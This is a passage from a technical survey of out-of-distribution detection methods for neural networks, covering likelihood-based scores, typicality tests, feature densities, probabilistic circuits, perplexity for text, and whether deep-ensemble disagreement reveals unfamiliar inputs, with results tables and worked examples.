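| Photographs | Photograph | 10,600 | 15,000 | −4,400 |
| Photographs | House number | 7,300 | 9,000 | −1,700 |
| Digits | Digit | 1,500 | 2,000 | −500 |
| Digits | Clothing | 5,000 | 6,500 | −1,500 |

Under the photograph model, the house number takes fewer bits than the photograph, so it looks more familiar. Subtracting the compressed size reverses the ranking, because the model saves 4,400 bits over PNG on the photograph but only 1,700 on the house number. Under the digit model, the digit correctly looks more familiar than the clothing until the same subtraction reverses that ranking. The correction failed in the same direction in Kim and Yoon's test, where AUROC fell from 97.9% to 34.1%.

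The score is also a likelihood ratio. A compressor that needs L(x) bits to encode x corresponds to a model that gives x a probability of about 2^(−L(x)), so PNG serves as the background model. PNG needs no training, but the score relies on PNG's compressed size being a suitable measure of simplicity for every dataset.

### The typicality test

If familiar inputs lie in the model's typical set, a log-likelihood far above average is as suspicious as one far below. Nalisnick and colleagues use this to test a batch of M inputs:

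ε = | average of −log p(x) over the batch − H |

H is the model's entropy, estimated by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. This gave better detection than averaging over samples from the model. The threshold is the value that 99% of scores stay below when batches of M held-out familiar images are drawn repeatedly.

With M = 1, the test is applied to single inputs, and it fails when unfamiliar inputs have likelihoods near the training average. The AUROC of 36.3% for CelebA under the CIFAR-10 model means the CelebA faces usually had likelihoods closer to that average than the CIFAR-10 test images did.

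Larger batches make small differences easier to detect because averaging the scores reduces random variation. Suppose unfamiliar inputs score one standard deviation above familiar ones on average, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the test catches about 6% of single unfamiliar inputs, 72% of batches of 10 and 99% of batches of 25.

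Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar pattern with Glow. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches the test rejected, with false alarm rates of 2% or less.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
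| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches do not help the test when unfamiliar inputs have the same average likelihood as the training data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. With Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did. Results also depend on the model. With a VAE trained on clothing images, the test rejected 99% of two-image batches of notMNIST letters, but with a PixelCNN trained on the same images, it rejected 1% at any batch size.

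Batch tests also assume that all the inputs in a batch come from the same source. If 1% of the inputs in a mixed stream are unfamiliar, a batch of 25 has a 78% chance of containing none of them, and a single unfamiliar input shifts the batch average by only 1/25 of its difference from a typical input. Such tests are better suited to detecting a change of camera or data supplier than to screening individual inputs.

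### Likelihood regret

Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020) proposed likelihood regret for VAEs. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe it as comparing an input's likelihood before and after a training step. In a VAE, the detector keeps the image generator fixed and refits only the guess q(z | x) about which codes could have produced this one image:

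regret(x) = bound after refitting − bound before refitting

Likelihood regret is the increase in a VAE's lower bound on log p(x) when its encoder is refitted to a single image. The method assumes that the encoder is already nearly optimal for familiar images but not for unfamiliar ones. If refitting raises the bound from −2,000 to −1,990 nats for a familiar image and from −1,400 to −1,330 for an unfamiliar one, the regrets are 10 and 70 nats. The unfamiliar image is therefore more suspicious, despite its higher likelihood.

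An unfamiliar image that the encoder happens to handle well will have a low regret and go undetected. Refitting also requires a separate optimisation for every input. It doesn't apply to ordinary flows, because they assign each image exactly one code and so have no guess to refit.

### Adding noise according to similarity

Kim and Yoon change the input image instead of the scoring formula. Noise makes pixels harder to predict and so lowers an image's likelihood. When they added Gaussian noise to SVHN images but not to CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC of plain likelihood rose from almost zero to nearly 100% once the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.01.

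They prove a bound that explains the effect. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the unfamiliar one and σ the standard deviation of the noise added to Q. In d dimensions, the average log-likelihood of familiar data exceeds that of the noisy unfamiliar data by at least

(d/2) log(exp(2H(Q)/d) + 2πeσ²) − H(P) − KL(P ‖ model)

The first term is a lower bound on the entropy of the noisy data. It grows with σ, while the other two terms do not change.

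A real detector cannot add noise only to the unfamiliar images, because it does not know which ones they are. Kim and Yoon's method, Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM), therefore sets the noise by similarity. A network pretrained on ImageNet computes each image's features, and λ(x) is the highest cosine similarity between these and the features of any training image. The noise has standard deviation

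σ(x) = α(1 − λ(x))

With α = 0.4, an image with λ = 0.95 receives noise of 0.02 and one with λ = 0.80 receives noise of 0.08. The flow then scores the noisy image. The table compares the AUROC of this method with those of two simpler versions, one that gives the flow only the noise and one that uses λ directly as the score.

| Familiar | Unfamiliar | Noisy image | Noise alone | Similarity alone |
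|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 99.2% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 98.3% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.5% |

Removing the image did not hurt detection on these pairs. The likelihood of pure noise depends almost entirely on the noise's strength, which λ alone sets. Kim and Yoon take the result as evidence that entropy, rather than the meaning of an image, governs a flow's likelihood. But the detector gets nearly all of its information from the pretrained network, and Kim and Yoon do not claim otherwise. Similarity alone matched or beat the noisy-image version on nine of the ten pairs tested.

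They argue that the flow can still contribute when similarity is a weak signal. To test this, they replaced λ with random numbers whose AUROC was about 75%. With SVHN as the familiar data, the combined method reached 78% to 82% on three dataset pairs. Plain likelihood exceeds 99% on the same pairs, so adding the random numbers removed most of the flow's advantage.

### Densities over a classifier's features

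Another way to avoid pixel detail is to fit a density to a classifier's internal features. The most common method represents each class by a Gaussian and uses the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest one as the score:

d²(x) = min over classes c of (G(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (G(x) − μ_c)

Here G(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features of familiar inputs vary around their class averages. A Gaussian's log-density is −d²/2 plus a constant, so the distance is equivalent to a likelihood score.

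Dividing by the covariance makes the distance relative to normal variation. Suppose two independent features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class average in the first feature has d² = 2²/4 = 1, which is ordinary, but an input 2 units away in the second has d² = 2²/0.25 = 16, which is highly unusual.

The Mahalanobis distance method assumes that unfamiliar inputs produce features far from those of every class. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Training had not taught the network to distinguish cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the method had an AUROC of only 53.7% even though the images were not adversarial.

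Combining the Mahalanobis distance with softmax confidence doesn't reliably solve the problem. Li and colleagues summed normalised versions of the Mahalanobis score and the maximum softmax probability. The sum beat both scores for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. When the features of two sets of inputs overlap, the logits overlap too, because the network computes the logits from the features.

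### Why a better density model can be a worse detector

A density model that fits its training data better can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which suggests that imperfect fit isn't the only problem. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's features for ImageNet images, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every feature as equally variable and independent of the others. The likelihood of familiar images fell, but detection improved at every step.

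One plausible reason is that the estimated covariance gives the most weight to directions in which familiar features vary least, whether or not unfamiliar images differ in those directions. Li and colleagues also trained RealNVP flows of several sizes on CelebA, a dataset of faces, and tested them on CIFAR-10. The flows that assigned higher likelihoods to faces were not consistently better at detecting the CIFAR-10 images.

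They explain the conflict with a one-dimensional example. Familiar data come from N(0, 1), unfamiliar data come from N(2, 1), and the model is N(μ, 1) with an adjustable mean μ. The best fit is μ = 0, which makes any value far from 0 suspicious, whether positive or negative. But the ratio that a detector needs is

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar) = exp(2x − 2)

and this grows with x, so only high values should count as suspicious. Moving μ towards minus infinity makes the model's ranking approach that rule.

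| Model mean μ | AUROC for N(2, 1) | AUROC for N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| −1 | 91.9% | 50.0% |
| Towards −∞ | 92.1% | 7.9% |

The last column, which is not part of Li and colleagues' example, shows that a wrong model helps only if its error happens to point away from the unfamiliar data. Of the three models, only the accurate one works equally well on both sides. The example is therefore a reason not to choose a detector by its likelihood on familiar data, but not a reason to prefer bad models in general. The same caution applies to the identity covariance, since only unfamiliar examples can show that it is the better choice.

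### Diffusion models and continuous flows

A diffusion model's training loss measures how badly the model removes noise from images. Li and colleagues used the loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, as a score and found that it could not detect unfamiliar images. Kamkari and colleagues found that estimated likelihoods also do not help a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 detect images from SVHN.

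Cao and colleagues describe two other diffusion-based scores that use more than one number from the model. Multiscale score matching examines the model's estimates of the density's gradient at many noise levels. DiffGuard uses the model to turn an image into noise and back, then examines the reconstruction.

Cao and colleagues themselves study continuous normalizing flows, which move a point gradually from noise to data. A network gives the point's velocity at each time t between 0 and 1. If x₀ is the noise that leads to x, then

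log p(x) = log p₀(x₀) − ∫₀¹ Tr(J(t)) dt

where p₀ is the density of the noise and J(t) contains the derivatives of the velocity with respect to position. The trace Tr(J(t)) measures how fast the flow is expanding the space around the point, which lowers the density there.

They tested the approach on recordings of children aged 6 to 11 reading aloud, with mispronounced speech sounds as the unfamiliar inputs. The model was F5-TTS, a speech generator trained on about 100,000 hours of speech. To judge one sound, they calculated the likelihood only for its part of the recording and treated the rest as context. They compared several scores, each on its own and relative to the same score computed under a different context.

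| Score | AUROC on its own | AUROC relative to another context |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 64.1% | 66.8% |
| Straightness of the path | 51.6% | 73.8% |

The straightness score relies on the model's training, which rewards straight paths from noise to speech, so a bent path suggests that the sound is unusual. In one example, a mispronounced vowel in "cat" had a higher likelihood than the correct vowel but followed a less direct path. Even so, a method based on speech recognition, which learns to tell sounds apart, reached 91.5% on the same task. These results cover only one application.

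### Probabilistic circuits

A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones. A product node multiplies distributions over separate variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions over the same variables. Each node is therefore a distribution over some of the variables, and the final node, the root, gives the likelihood of the whole input.

Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the likelihoods at many nodes instead of only the root. If L(x) is the vector of these likelihoods, their score for a batch is

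‖average of L(x) over the batch − expected value of L(x) under the model‖

A batch of unfamiliar inputs can have an ordinary likelihood at the circuit's root but unusual likelihoods at the nodes for particular variables. The circuit gives the exact expected value and covariance of L(x), so setting the threshold requires no held-out familiar data. The method currently handles only discrete variables.

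The experiments used five tabular datasets, treating one class as familiar and each of the others as unfamiliar, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%. The table shows the share of unfamiliar batches detected.

| Batch size | Many nodes | Typicality | Root likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| 10 | 71.6% | 35.2% | 27.6% |
| 100 | 98.7% | 60.8% | 54.2% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 85.1% | 77.4% |

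The many-node test flags single inputs from these collections no more often than its nominal false alarm rate. In a similar test on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, it detected 41.9% of single unfamiliar images with a false alarm rate of 9.9%, while typicality detected 62.4%. Its advantage for tabular batches of 10 is uncertain, because the paper's comparison of node types gives 36.9% for what appears to be the same set of nodes. At a batch size of 100, a standard test that compares the batch directly with samples from the circuit detected 97.9%, so most of the gain may come from using more than one number rather than from this particular choice of numbers.

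Larger batches make the tests more sensitive to errors in the model as well as to unfamiliar data. With batches of 1,000 inputs, the many-node test wrongly rejected 17.8% of familiar tabular batches, while the typicality test wrongly rejected 75.3%. On full-size MNIST images, which the circuit models less accurately, the many-node test wrongly rejected 82.3% of familiar batches.

### Perplexity and unfamiliar text

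For text, a language model gives the probability of each word (or piece of a word) from the words before it. Perplexity turns the likelihood of a text with n words into an average per word:

perplexity(x) = exp(−(log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})) / n)

If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is about 4.6, the same as if the model had chosen evenly among 4.6 words each time. A detector flags text with high perplexity as unfamiliar. Perplexity divides the log-likelihood by the number of words because every extra word lowers the total likelihood, even in ordinary text.

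*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal, Arora and colleagues, 2019) tested likelihood scores on requests to digital assistants. The scores used the likelihood of the whole sentence without adjusting for length, so sentence length may account for part of the results.

In one test, the familiar sentences were about subjects such as alarms and the weather. For the unfamiliar ones, annotators wrote roughly 4,600 requests that the assistant could not handle, such as "how much did I spend yesterday". In the other test, the researchers removed whole types of request from the training data of an existing collection and used them as the unfamiliar sentences. The figures are AUROCs.

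| Score | Newly written requests | Removed request types |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70.8% | 93.5% |
| Softmax outputs compared with class frequencies | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Language-model likelihood | 95.4% | 81.7% |
| Likelihood ratio, best background model | 96.4% | 94.0% |
| Likelihood ratio with a class-based language model | 98.2% | 95.8% |

Likelihood detected the newly written requests well but was clearly worse than MSP on the removed types. This is probably because the new requests differ in wording and subject from anything in the training data, while the removed types share the collection's style. MSP's poor result on the new requests is weak evidence about softmax scores in general, because the classes in that collection vary in size and accounting for this raised AUROC to 95.8%.

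For the ratio, Gangal and colleagues trained the background model on sentences with about half the words replaced at random. All three ways of choosing the replacements improved detection of the removed types. On the new requests, two of the three lowered AUROC slightly, to 94.7% and 93.6%, although Gangal and colleagues write that ratios always outperform plain likelihood.

The best score in both tests came from a language model that also receives the class of the request. Its likelihood for a sentence is

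p(x) = sum over classes y of p(x | y) p(y)

so it uses the training labels as well as the wording. All of these were small models trained only on the assistant's own requests. A general-purpose language model trained on web text would probably find "how much did I spend yesterday" unremarkable, because its perplexity measures how usual a sentence is in the text it learned from, which need not match what the assistant can handle.

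## Does disagreement within an ensemble reveal an unfamiliar input?

Networks trained separately on the same data will mostly agree about familiar inputs, because training pushes them all towards the same labels. Training doesn't push them to agree about unfamiliar inputs, so their outputs may differ there. Disagreement could therefore indicate that an input is unfamiliar, and measuring it requires neither a density model nor examples of unfamiliar inputs.

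### Deep ensembles and dropout

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles in 2016. A developer trains M networks with the same design on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. If q_m is the list of softmax outputs from member m, the ensemble's prediction is their average:

q̄(x) = (q₁(x) + … + q_M(x)) / M

Larger ensembles need more computation. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods in *probly*. On one graphics processor, training a single ImageNet network took about 3 hours, and training a ten-member ensemble took about 25 hours. Every input must also pass through all ten networks.

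Dropout at test time, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, needs only one trained network. Dropout sets randomly chosen internal values to zero during training, and developers normally switch it off afterwards. If it stays on, the same input gives a slightly different output on each run, and a detector can treat each run as a separate ensemble member. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, a survey by Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), concludes that separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates, because training can lead them to quite different solutions.

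### Splitting an ensemble's uncertainty

The entropy of a prediction over K classes is

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

It is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and log₂ K bits when every class has an equal share. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the sum of two parts:

H(q̄) = (H(q₁) + … + H(q_M)) / M + I

The first part is the average entropy of the members' own predictions. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. It equals the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from q̄, so it is zero only when all members give identical probabilities. The table shows this calculation for two members of a cat-dog classifier.

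| Members' probabilities for "cat" | Entropy of the average | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, each member makes a fairly confident prediction, but the predictions contradict each other. When both members give 0.5, their predictions match and the label is unclear to both, as might happen with a blurred picture of a cat. Mutual information distinguishes these two cases. The entropy and maximum softmax probability (MSP) of the averaged prediction do not, because the average is 50% in both.

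The method fails in the case shown in the bottom row. If the input is an airplane and both members assign 99% probability to "cat", every number in the row is close to zero and the detector accepts the input. This can easily happen because all the members were trained on the same task and data and may rely on the same features. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' search for fooling images also succeeded against the average of three differently designed networks.

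Researchers usually call the mean member entropy aleatoric uncertainty, which more data would not remove. They call the mutual information epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that this division is a modelling convention that depends on the type of model and the features it receives. For instance, a label that is unclear from a grey photograph may be obvious from a colour one.

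### Evidence that ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) cites several studies in which deep ensembles performed well, including a comparison on shifted data by Ovadia and colleagues (2019). Jain and Bates credit this success to the ensemble's averaged probabilities, so it is not direct evidence that disagreement is responsible.

Hofman and colleagues tested disagreement more directly by scoring inputs with the ensemble's mutual information. Their ImageNet networks were ResNet-50s. The near sets were SSB-hard and NINCO, which contain classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, and the far sets were iNaturalist and Textures. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

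| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7% | 77.9% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 78.8% | 80.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 77.3% | 78.0% | 83.8% | 89.4% |
| Ten networks, mutual information | 78.3% | 82.0% | 90.1% | 92.8% |
| Same ten networks, entropy range | 80.0% | 82.8% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
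| Ten final layers on one shared network | 68.1% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 49.8% |

The ensemble beat the single network on all four tests, but by only 0.6 percentage points on near ImageNet inputs. A single network with temperature scaling did slightly better than the ensemble on those inputs, with about a tenth of the training compute. All ten ImageNet members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training, so fully independent networks might disagree more. Dropout did no better than a single network on ImageNet and clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

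The "entropy range" row uses the same trained networks with a different formula. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. It then subtracts the lowest entropy of any prediction within those limits from the highest. If two members give "cat" 0.9 and 0.6, the range is 0.50 bits, whereas mutual information is 0.09 bits. The formula therefore gives more weight than mutual information does to one member being much less sure than another, even when both choose the same label. Changing the formula improved the AUROC on all four tests.

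Ensemble members that shared every layer except the last performed at chance on CIFAR-10. Their final layers all received the same features, which limited how differently they could respond to an unfamiliar image.

### Disagreement at ImageNet scale

The idea that ensemble members disagree more as inputs move away from the training data is usually demonstrated on simple, low-dimensional data. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tested it on photographs. They trained five ResNet-50s from different random starts on 200 ImageNet classes and evaluated them on nine unfamiliar datasets, including medical images and noise. The table gives FPR95.

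| Score | Average of nine sets | Near ImageNet classes | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, entropy | 62.1% | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| One network, energy | 47.7% | 82.6% | 46.2% |
| Ensemble, entropy of the average | 58.0% | 80.9% | 57.2% |
| Ensemble, mean member entropy | 57.5% | 80.4% | 52.3% |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 78.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% |
| Ensemble, average energy | 43.4% | 80.5% | 40.1% |

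Mutual information detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of a single network, which cannot reflect disagreement. On iNaturalist, mutual information accepted 90.1% of the unfamiliar images, close to the 95% that random scores would accept. Mean member entropy, which excludes disagreement, did slightly better on average than the entropy of the averaged prediction, which includes it.

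Xia and Bouganis explain that high uncertainty in each member leaves little room for disagreement. In the cat-dog table, members at 0.6 and 0.4 choose opposite labels, but their mutual information is only 0.03 bits because neither is confident. Unfamiliar photographs often make every member uncertain. Mean member entropy then works well as a detector, but mutual information fails because it stays low.

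Disagreement could still add useful information to the members' own uncertainty. To check, Xia and Bouganis compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same mean member entropy. Mutual information was slightly higher for images from Textures than for familiar images, but about the same for the other two sets. It also varied much less than mean member entropy, so it had little influence on their sum. One reason to expect this is that the mutual information of five members cannot exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, while entropy over 200 classes can reach 7.6 bits.

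The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information was the best score. The creators of this set selected unfamiliar images that a trained ResNet was confident about. Xia and Bouganis suggest that this selection made each member more confident, which allowed the members' predictions to contradict one another. Disagreement may be most useful for images on which a single network is confidently wrong, if the other members do not make the same mistake. It may still fail against an attacker who targets the whole ensemble.

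Much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Hofman and colleagues comes from differences in how well the single networks performed. Mutual information had an AUROC of 82.0% on iNaturalist in Xia and Bouganis's test and the same figure on Hofman and colleagues' two far sets, but the single network scored 89.6% in Xia and Bouganis's test and 77.9% in Hofman and colleagues'. The tests used different numbers of classes and ensemble members, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, whether disagreement appears to help depends heavily on how well the single network already detects unfamiliar inputs.

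### Why averaging helps even if disagreement does not

The claim that averaging several networks' scores gives a better detector is separate from the claim that the amount of disagreement between the networks measures unfamiliarity, though people often treat them as one. Averaging can help even if disagreement doesn't measure unfamiliarity. For example, if two networks give one image familiarity scores of 6 and 6 and another image scores of 9 and 3, both images average 6, so a detector that uses the average can't distinguish them, even though the networks disagree about the second image.

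Xia and Bouganis's explanation for the benefit of averaging is that each member is itself a detector and makes mistakes on different inputs. They support this with a standard inequality. Suppose each member's score is converted into a probability P_m that the input is unfamiliar. For an unfamiliar input,

−log(average of P_m) ≤ average of (−log P_m)

If two members give the correct label probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, their losses are 1.61 and 0.22 nats, an average of 0.92. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69. The inequality guarantees only that the combined detector's loss is no higher than the members' average loss. The combination may not beat the best member or improve AUROC or FPR95.

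The experiments fit this explanation. Averaging the energy score across the ensemble, which doesn't measure disagreement, reduced FPR95 from 47.7% to 43.4% and gave the best overall result. But one network with the energy score outperformed, on average, five networks with any score based on softmax outputs. A developer with a limited budget should therefore try a different score before training more networks.

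In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) show how much ensemble members can differ as detectors. They trained five networks of the same design on ImageNet with different random seeds. Their accuracies were all between 74.2% and 74.5%, but MSP's FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 55.7% to 61.0%. For RankFeat, a method that removes the dominant pattern from a network's internal features before scoring, FPR95 ranged from 46.6% to 84.7% across five networks on the same unfamiliar set. When a published comparison uses only one network per method, the differences it reports may therefore be due as much to the random seed as to the method.

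Fang and colleagues average the members' logits or features and give the result to an ordinary detector. They report better and more stable detection across several methods and network designs. They advise against combining the members' final yes-or-no decisions, because the errors can accumulate. They also prove a result in favour of averaging, but it concerns the gap between simple linear classifiers' accuracy on familiar and shifted data, so it does not show that averaging improves the detection of new classes.

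If ensembles help because their combined predictions are better, one larger network might do as well. Abe and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* and concluded that a larger single network can reproduce the ensemble's advantages in uncertainty estimation and under distribution shift. Xia and Bouganis's ensemble had an error rate of 16.3%, against an average of 19.0% for its members, so better classification may account for part of its advantage in detection.

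### What happens as training data grow

Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the right model, so it should shrink as the training set grows. Jain and Bates prove this for mutual information under standard statistical assumptions. With two classes, if p is the true probability of one class and v is the variance of the model's estimate of p, then for large training sets

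I ≈ v / (2p(1 − p))

in nats, and v shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. If p = 0.9 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05, mutual information is about 0.014 nats. With four times as much data it falls to about 0.0035 nats.

Epistemic uncertainty has two sources: the particular examples in the training set and randomness in the training itself. A deep ensemble captures only the second, because every member trains on the same examples. To compare the two sources, Jain and Bates repeatedly gave the training examples random weights and trained an ensemble on each reweighted set. Training randomness accounted for most of the epistemic uncertainty in their experiments. This is good evidence that ensembles can estimate epistemic uncertainty, but it doesn't show whether epistemic uncertainty indicates unfamiliarity.

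Li and colleagues argue that ensemble disagreement does not reveal whether an input is unfamiliar, because the epistemic uncertainty it measures is about the input's label. With unlimited familiar data, this uncertainty would vanish for every input, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

They demonstrated the effect with a linear classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks, built on the features of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They used a Laplace approximation instead of training an ensemble, representing uncertainty about the classifier's weights as a Gaussian centered on the best-fitting values. As they added training data, the Gaussian narrowed and detection got worse, until the method behaved almost like a single classifier with fixed weights.

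The argument shows that epistemic uncertainty and unfamiliarity are different quantities, but it is less conclusive about whether disagreement can detect unfamiliar inputs. In Jain and Bates's formula, the factor 1/n is the same for every input, so more data shrinks all the values together and need not change their order, and AUROC depends only on that order. More data more clearly weakens detection when the score adds disagreement to the members' own uncertainty, because disagreement then makes up less and less of the total.

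The disagreement may also never vanish in a deep ensemble. Jain and Bates's theorem and Li and colleagues' limiting argument both assume that enough data would determine the model's parameters, which need not be true of large neural networks. Two networks can give identical answers on all familiar inputs but different answers on unfamiliar ones, and no amount of familiar data would remove that difference. Li and colleagues' demonstration cannot test this, because all the versions of their classifier used the same features and could differ only in the last layer.

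### Graph networks that hardly disagree

For some types of network, ensemble members disagree little even when training data is limited. A graph neural network processes items joined by links, such as sensors on a road network or atoms in a molecule, and each layer combines an item's features with those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of these networks on eight datasets.

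One study measured how much more probability an ensemble gave to the correct answers than a single network did. Earlier studies in computer vision had found gains of about 20%. Five-member graph ensembles gained less than 1% on classification tasks and typically about 5% on tasks that predict a number. Ten members gave virtually the same results. Averaging the members' weights into one network generally gave worse results, which showed that the weights differed, but the members' predictions were nearly identical. Under covariate shift, errors increased, but the ensemble's gain stayed below 3%.

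On a road dataset, the networks estimated traffic speeds at places without measurements. The ensemble predicted speeds better than a constant guess, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But it was so overconfident that its log loss, which penalises misplaced confidence, was worse, at 2.39 against 1.37. Its uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes highest at places whose measured speeds it had been trained on.

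Vieira and colleagues trace the agreement partly to smoothing. All members match the known values at the labelled points, and their predictions change only gradually between neighbours, so they cannot drift far apart in between. If the members fit the labels exactly, the total variance of their predictions over the graph is at most

(ρ − E_min) / λ

Here ρ is the average roughness of the predictions, measured by the squared differences between neighbours, and E_min is the lowest roughness that predictions fitting the labels can have. The number λ is small when some points are poorly connected to labelled ones. On a chain with a labelled point at each end, λ is 2 with one unlabelled point in between and about 0.10 with nine, so the longer gap allows about twenty times as much variance.

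The study measured the quality of predicted probabilities and did not test the detection of unfamiliar inputs. But it shows that the amount of disagreement depends on the network's design as well as the training data. Ensemble members can agree because their design leads to similar predictions, even where the data provide little basis for confidence.

### Attempts to restore disagreement

One remedy is to reward members for disagreeing on a collection of unlabelled inputs while they continue to fit the labelled training data. The training loss then has the form

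average classification loss on labelled data − λ × average disagreement on unlabelled inputs

where λ sets the strength of the reward. Two members of a car-truck classifier could satisfy both aims by labelling every car and truck correctly but giving opposite answers for dogs. If both were certain, their mutual information on dogs would be 1 bit. As with outlier exposure, the benefit depends on what the collection contains. If the collection also contains many familiar inputs, the reward encourages members to disagree about those too, which can reduce accuracy or cause false alarms.

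Other methods, such as Deep Anti-Regularized Ensembles (DARE), need no unlabelled data. DARE makes each network's weights as large as possible while the network still fits the training data, which should make its outputs erratic on unfamiliar inputs. In Hofman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, DARE had an AUROC of 87.9% on near inputs and 91.4% on far ones, only slightly better than a single network and worse than an ordinary ensemble (90.1% and 92.8%).

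Another method in the same comparison, credal relative likelihood, starts each member with a strong bias towards a different class. It had the highest AUROC of the methods tested on near ImageNet inputs, at 80.6%. But an ordinary ensemble with the same entropy-range score reached 80.0%, and did slightly better on far ImageNet inputs and on both CIFAR-10 tests. Most of the improvement over mutual information therefore came from the scoring formula, and very little from the extra diversity.

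Another approach is to keep the same networks and look for disagreement that softmax has hidden. Suppose two members both choose "cat", with a logit of 0 for "dog" and logits of 10 and 5 for "cat". Their probabilities for "cat" are 0.99995 and 0.993, so they seem to agree closely even though one logit is twice the other. Toure and Stephens (2026) describe the general limit in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. The variance of the members' probabilities for a class cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), where μ is their average, and this bound approaches zero as μ approaches 0 or 1, however much the logits differ.

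Their score divides each class's variance by its average probability, so that disagreement about unlikely classes counts for more:

(Var(p₁)/μ₁ + … + Var(p_K)/μ_K) / 2

They report that this sum had the highest AUROC in tests on medical and ordinary images. The sum approximates mutual information, so any large difference between the two must come from inputs on which the approximation is poor. The sum also stays close to zero when all members are nearly certain of the same class. Toure and Stephens found that how a model represents uncertainty about its weights mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

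Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, compares the logits themselves. The method uses a Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution for each weight and can generate many slightly different networks from it. For each of M sampled networks, it takes the logit z_m of the ensemble's predicted class, replaces any negative value with a tiny positive one and calculates each network's share of the total:

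η_m = z_m / (z₁ + … + z_M)
D = 1 / (η₁² + … + η_M²)

D equals M when all the logits are the same and falls towards 1 when one dominates, so a low value is suspicious. For logits of 10 and 5, the shares are 2/3 and 1/3, and D is 1.8 out of a possible 2. The same formula applied to the corresponding probabilities gives 1.99998, which shows almost no disagreement.

Adding 100 to every logit would leave all the softmax outputs unchanged but raise D from 1.8 to 1.999. D therefore depends on the overall level of the logits, which ordinary classification training does not fix. Raina reports that in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, logit disagreement was often much better than mutual information and otherwise equal to it, but only about as good as the entropy of the averaged prediction. Calculating each score took 500 sampled networks. In the CIFAR-10 tests, Raina multiplied the standard deviations of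 the final layer's weights by 100 after training to make the samples differ more, so part of the disagreement came from that adjustment rather than from what the network had learned.

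## What do self-supervised scores add?

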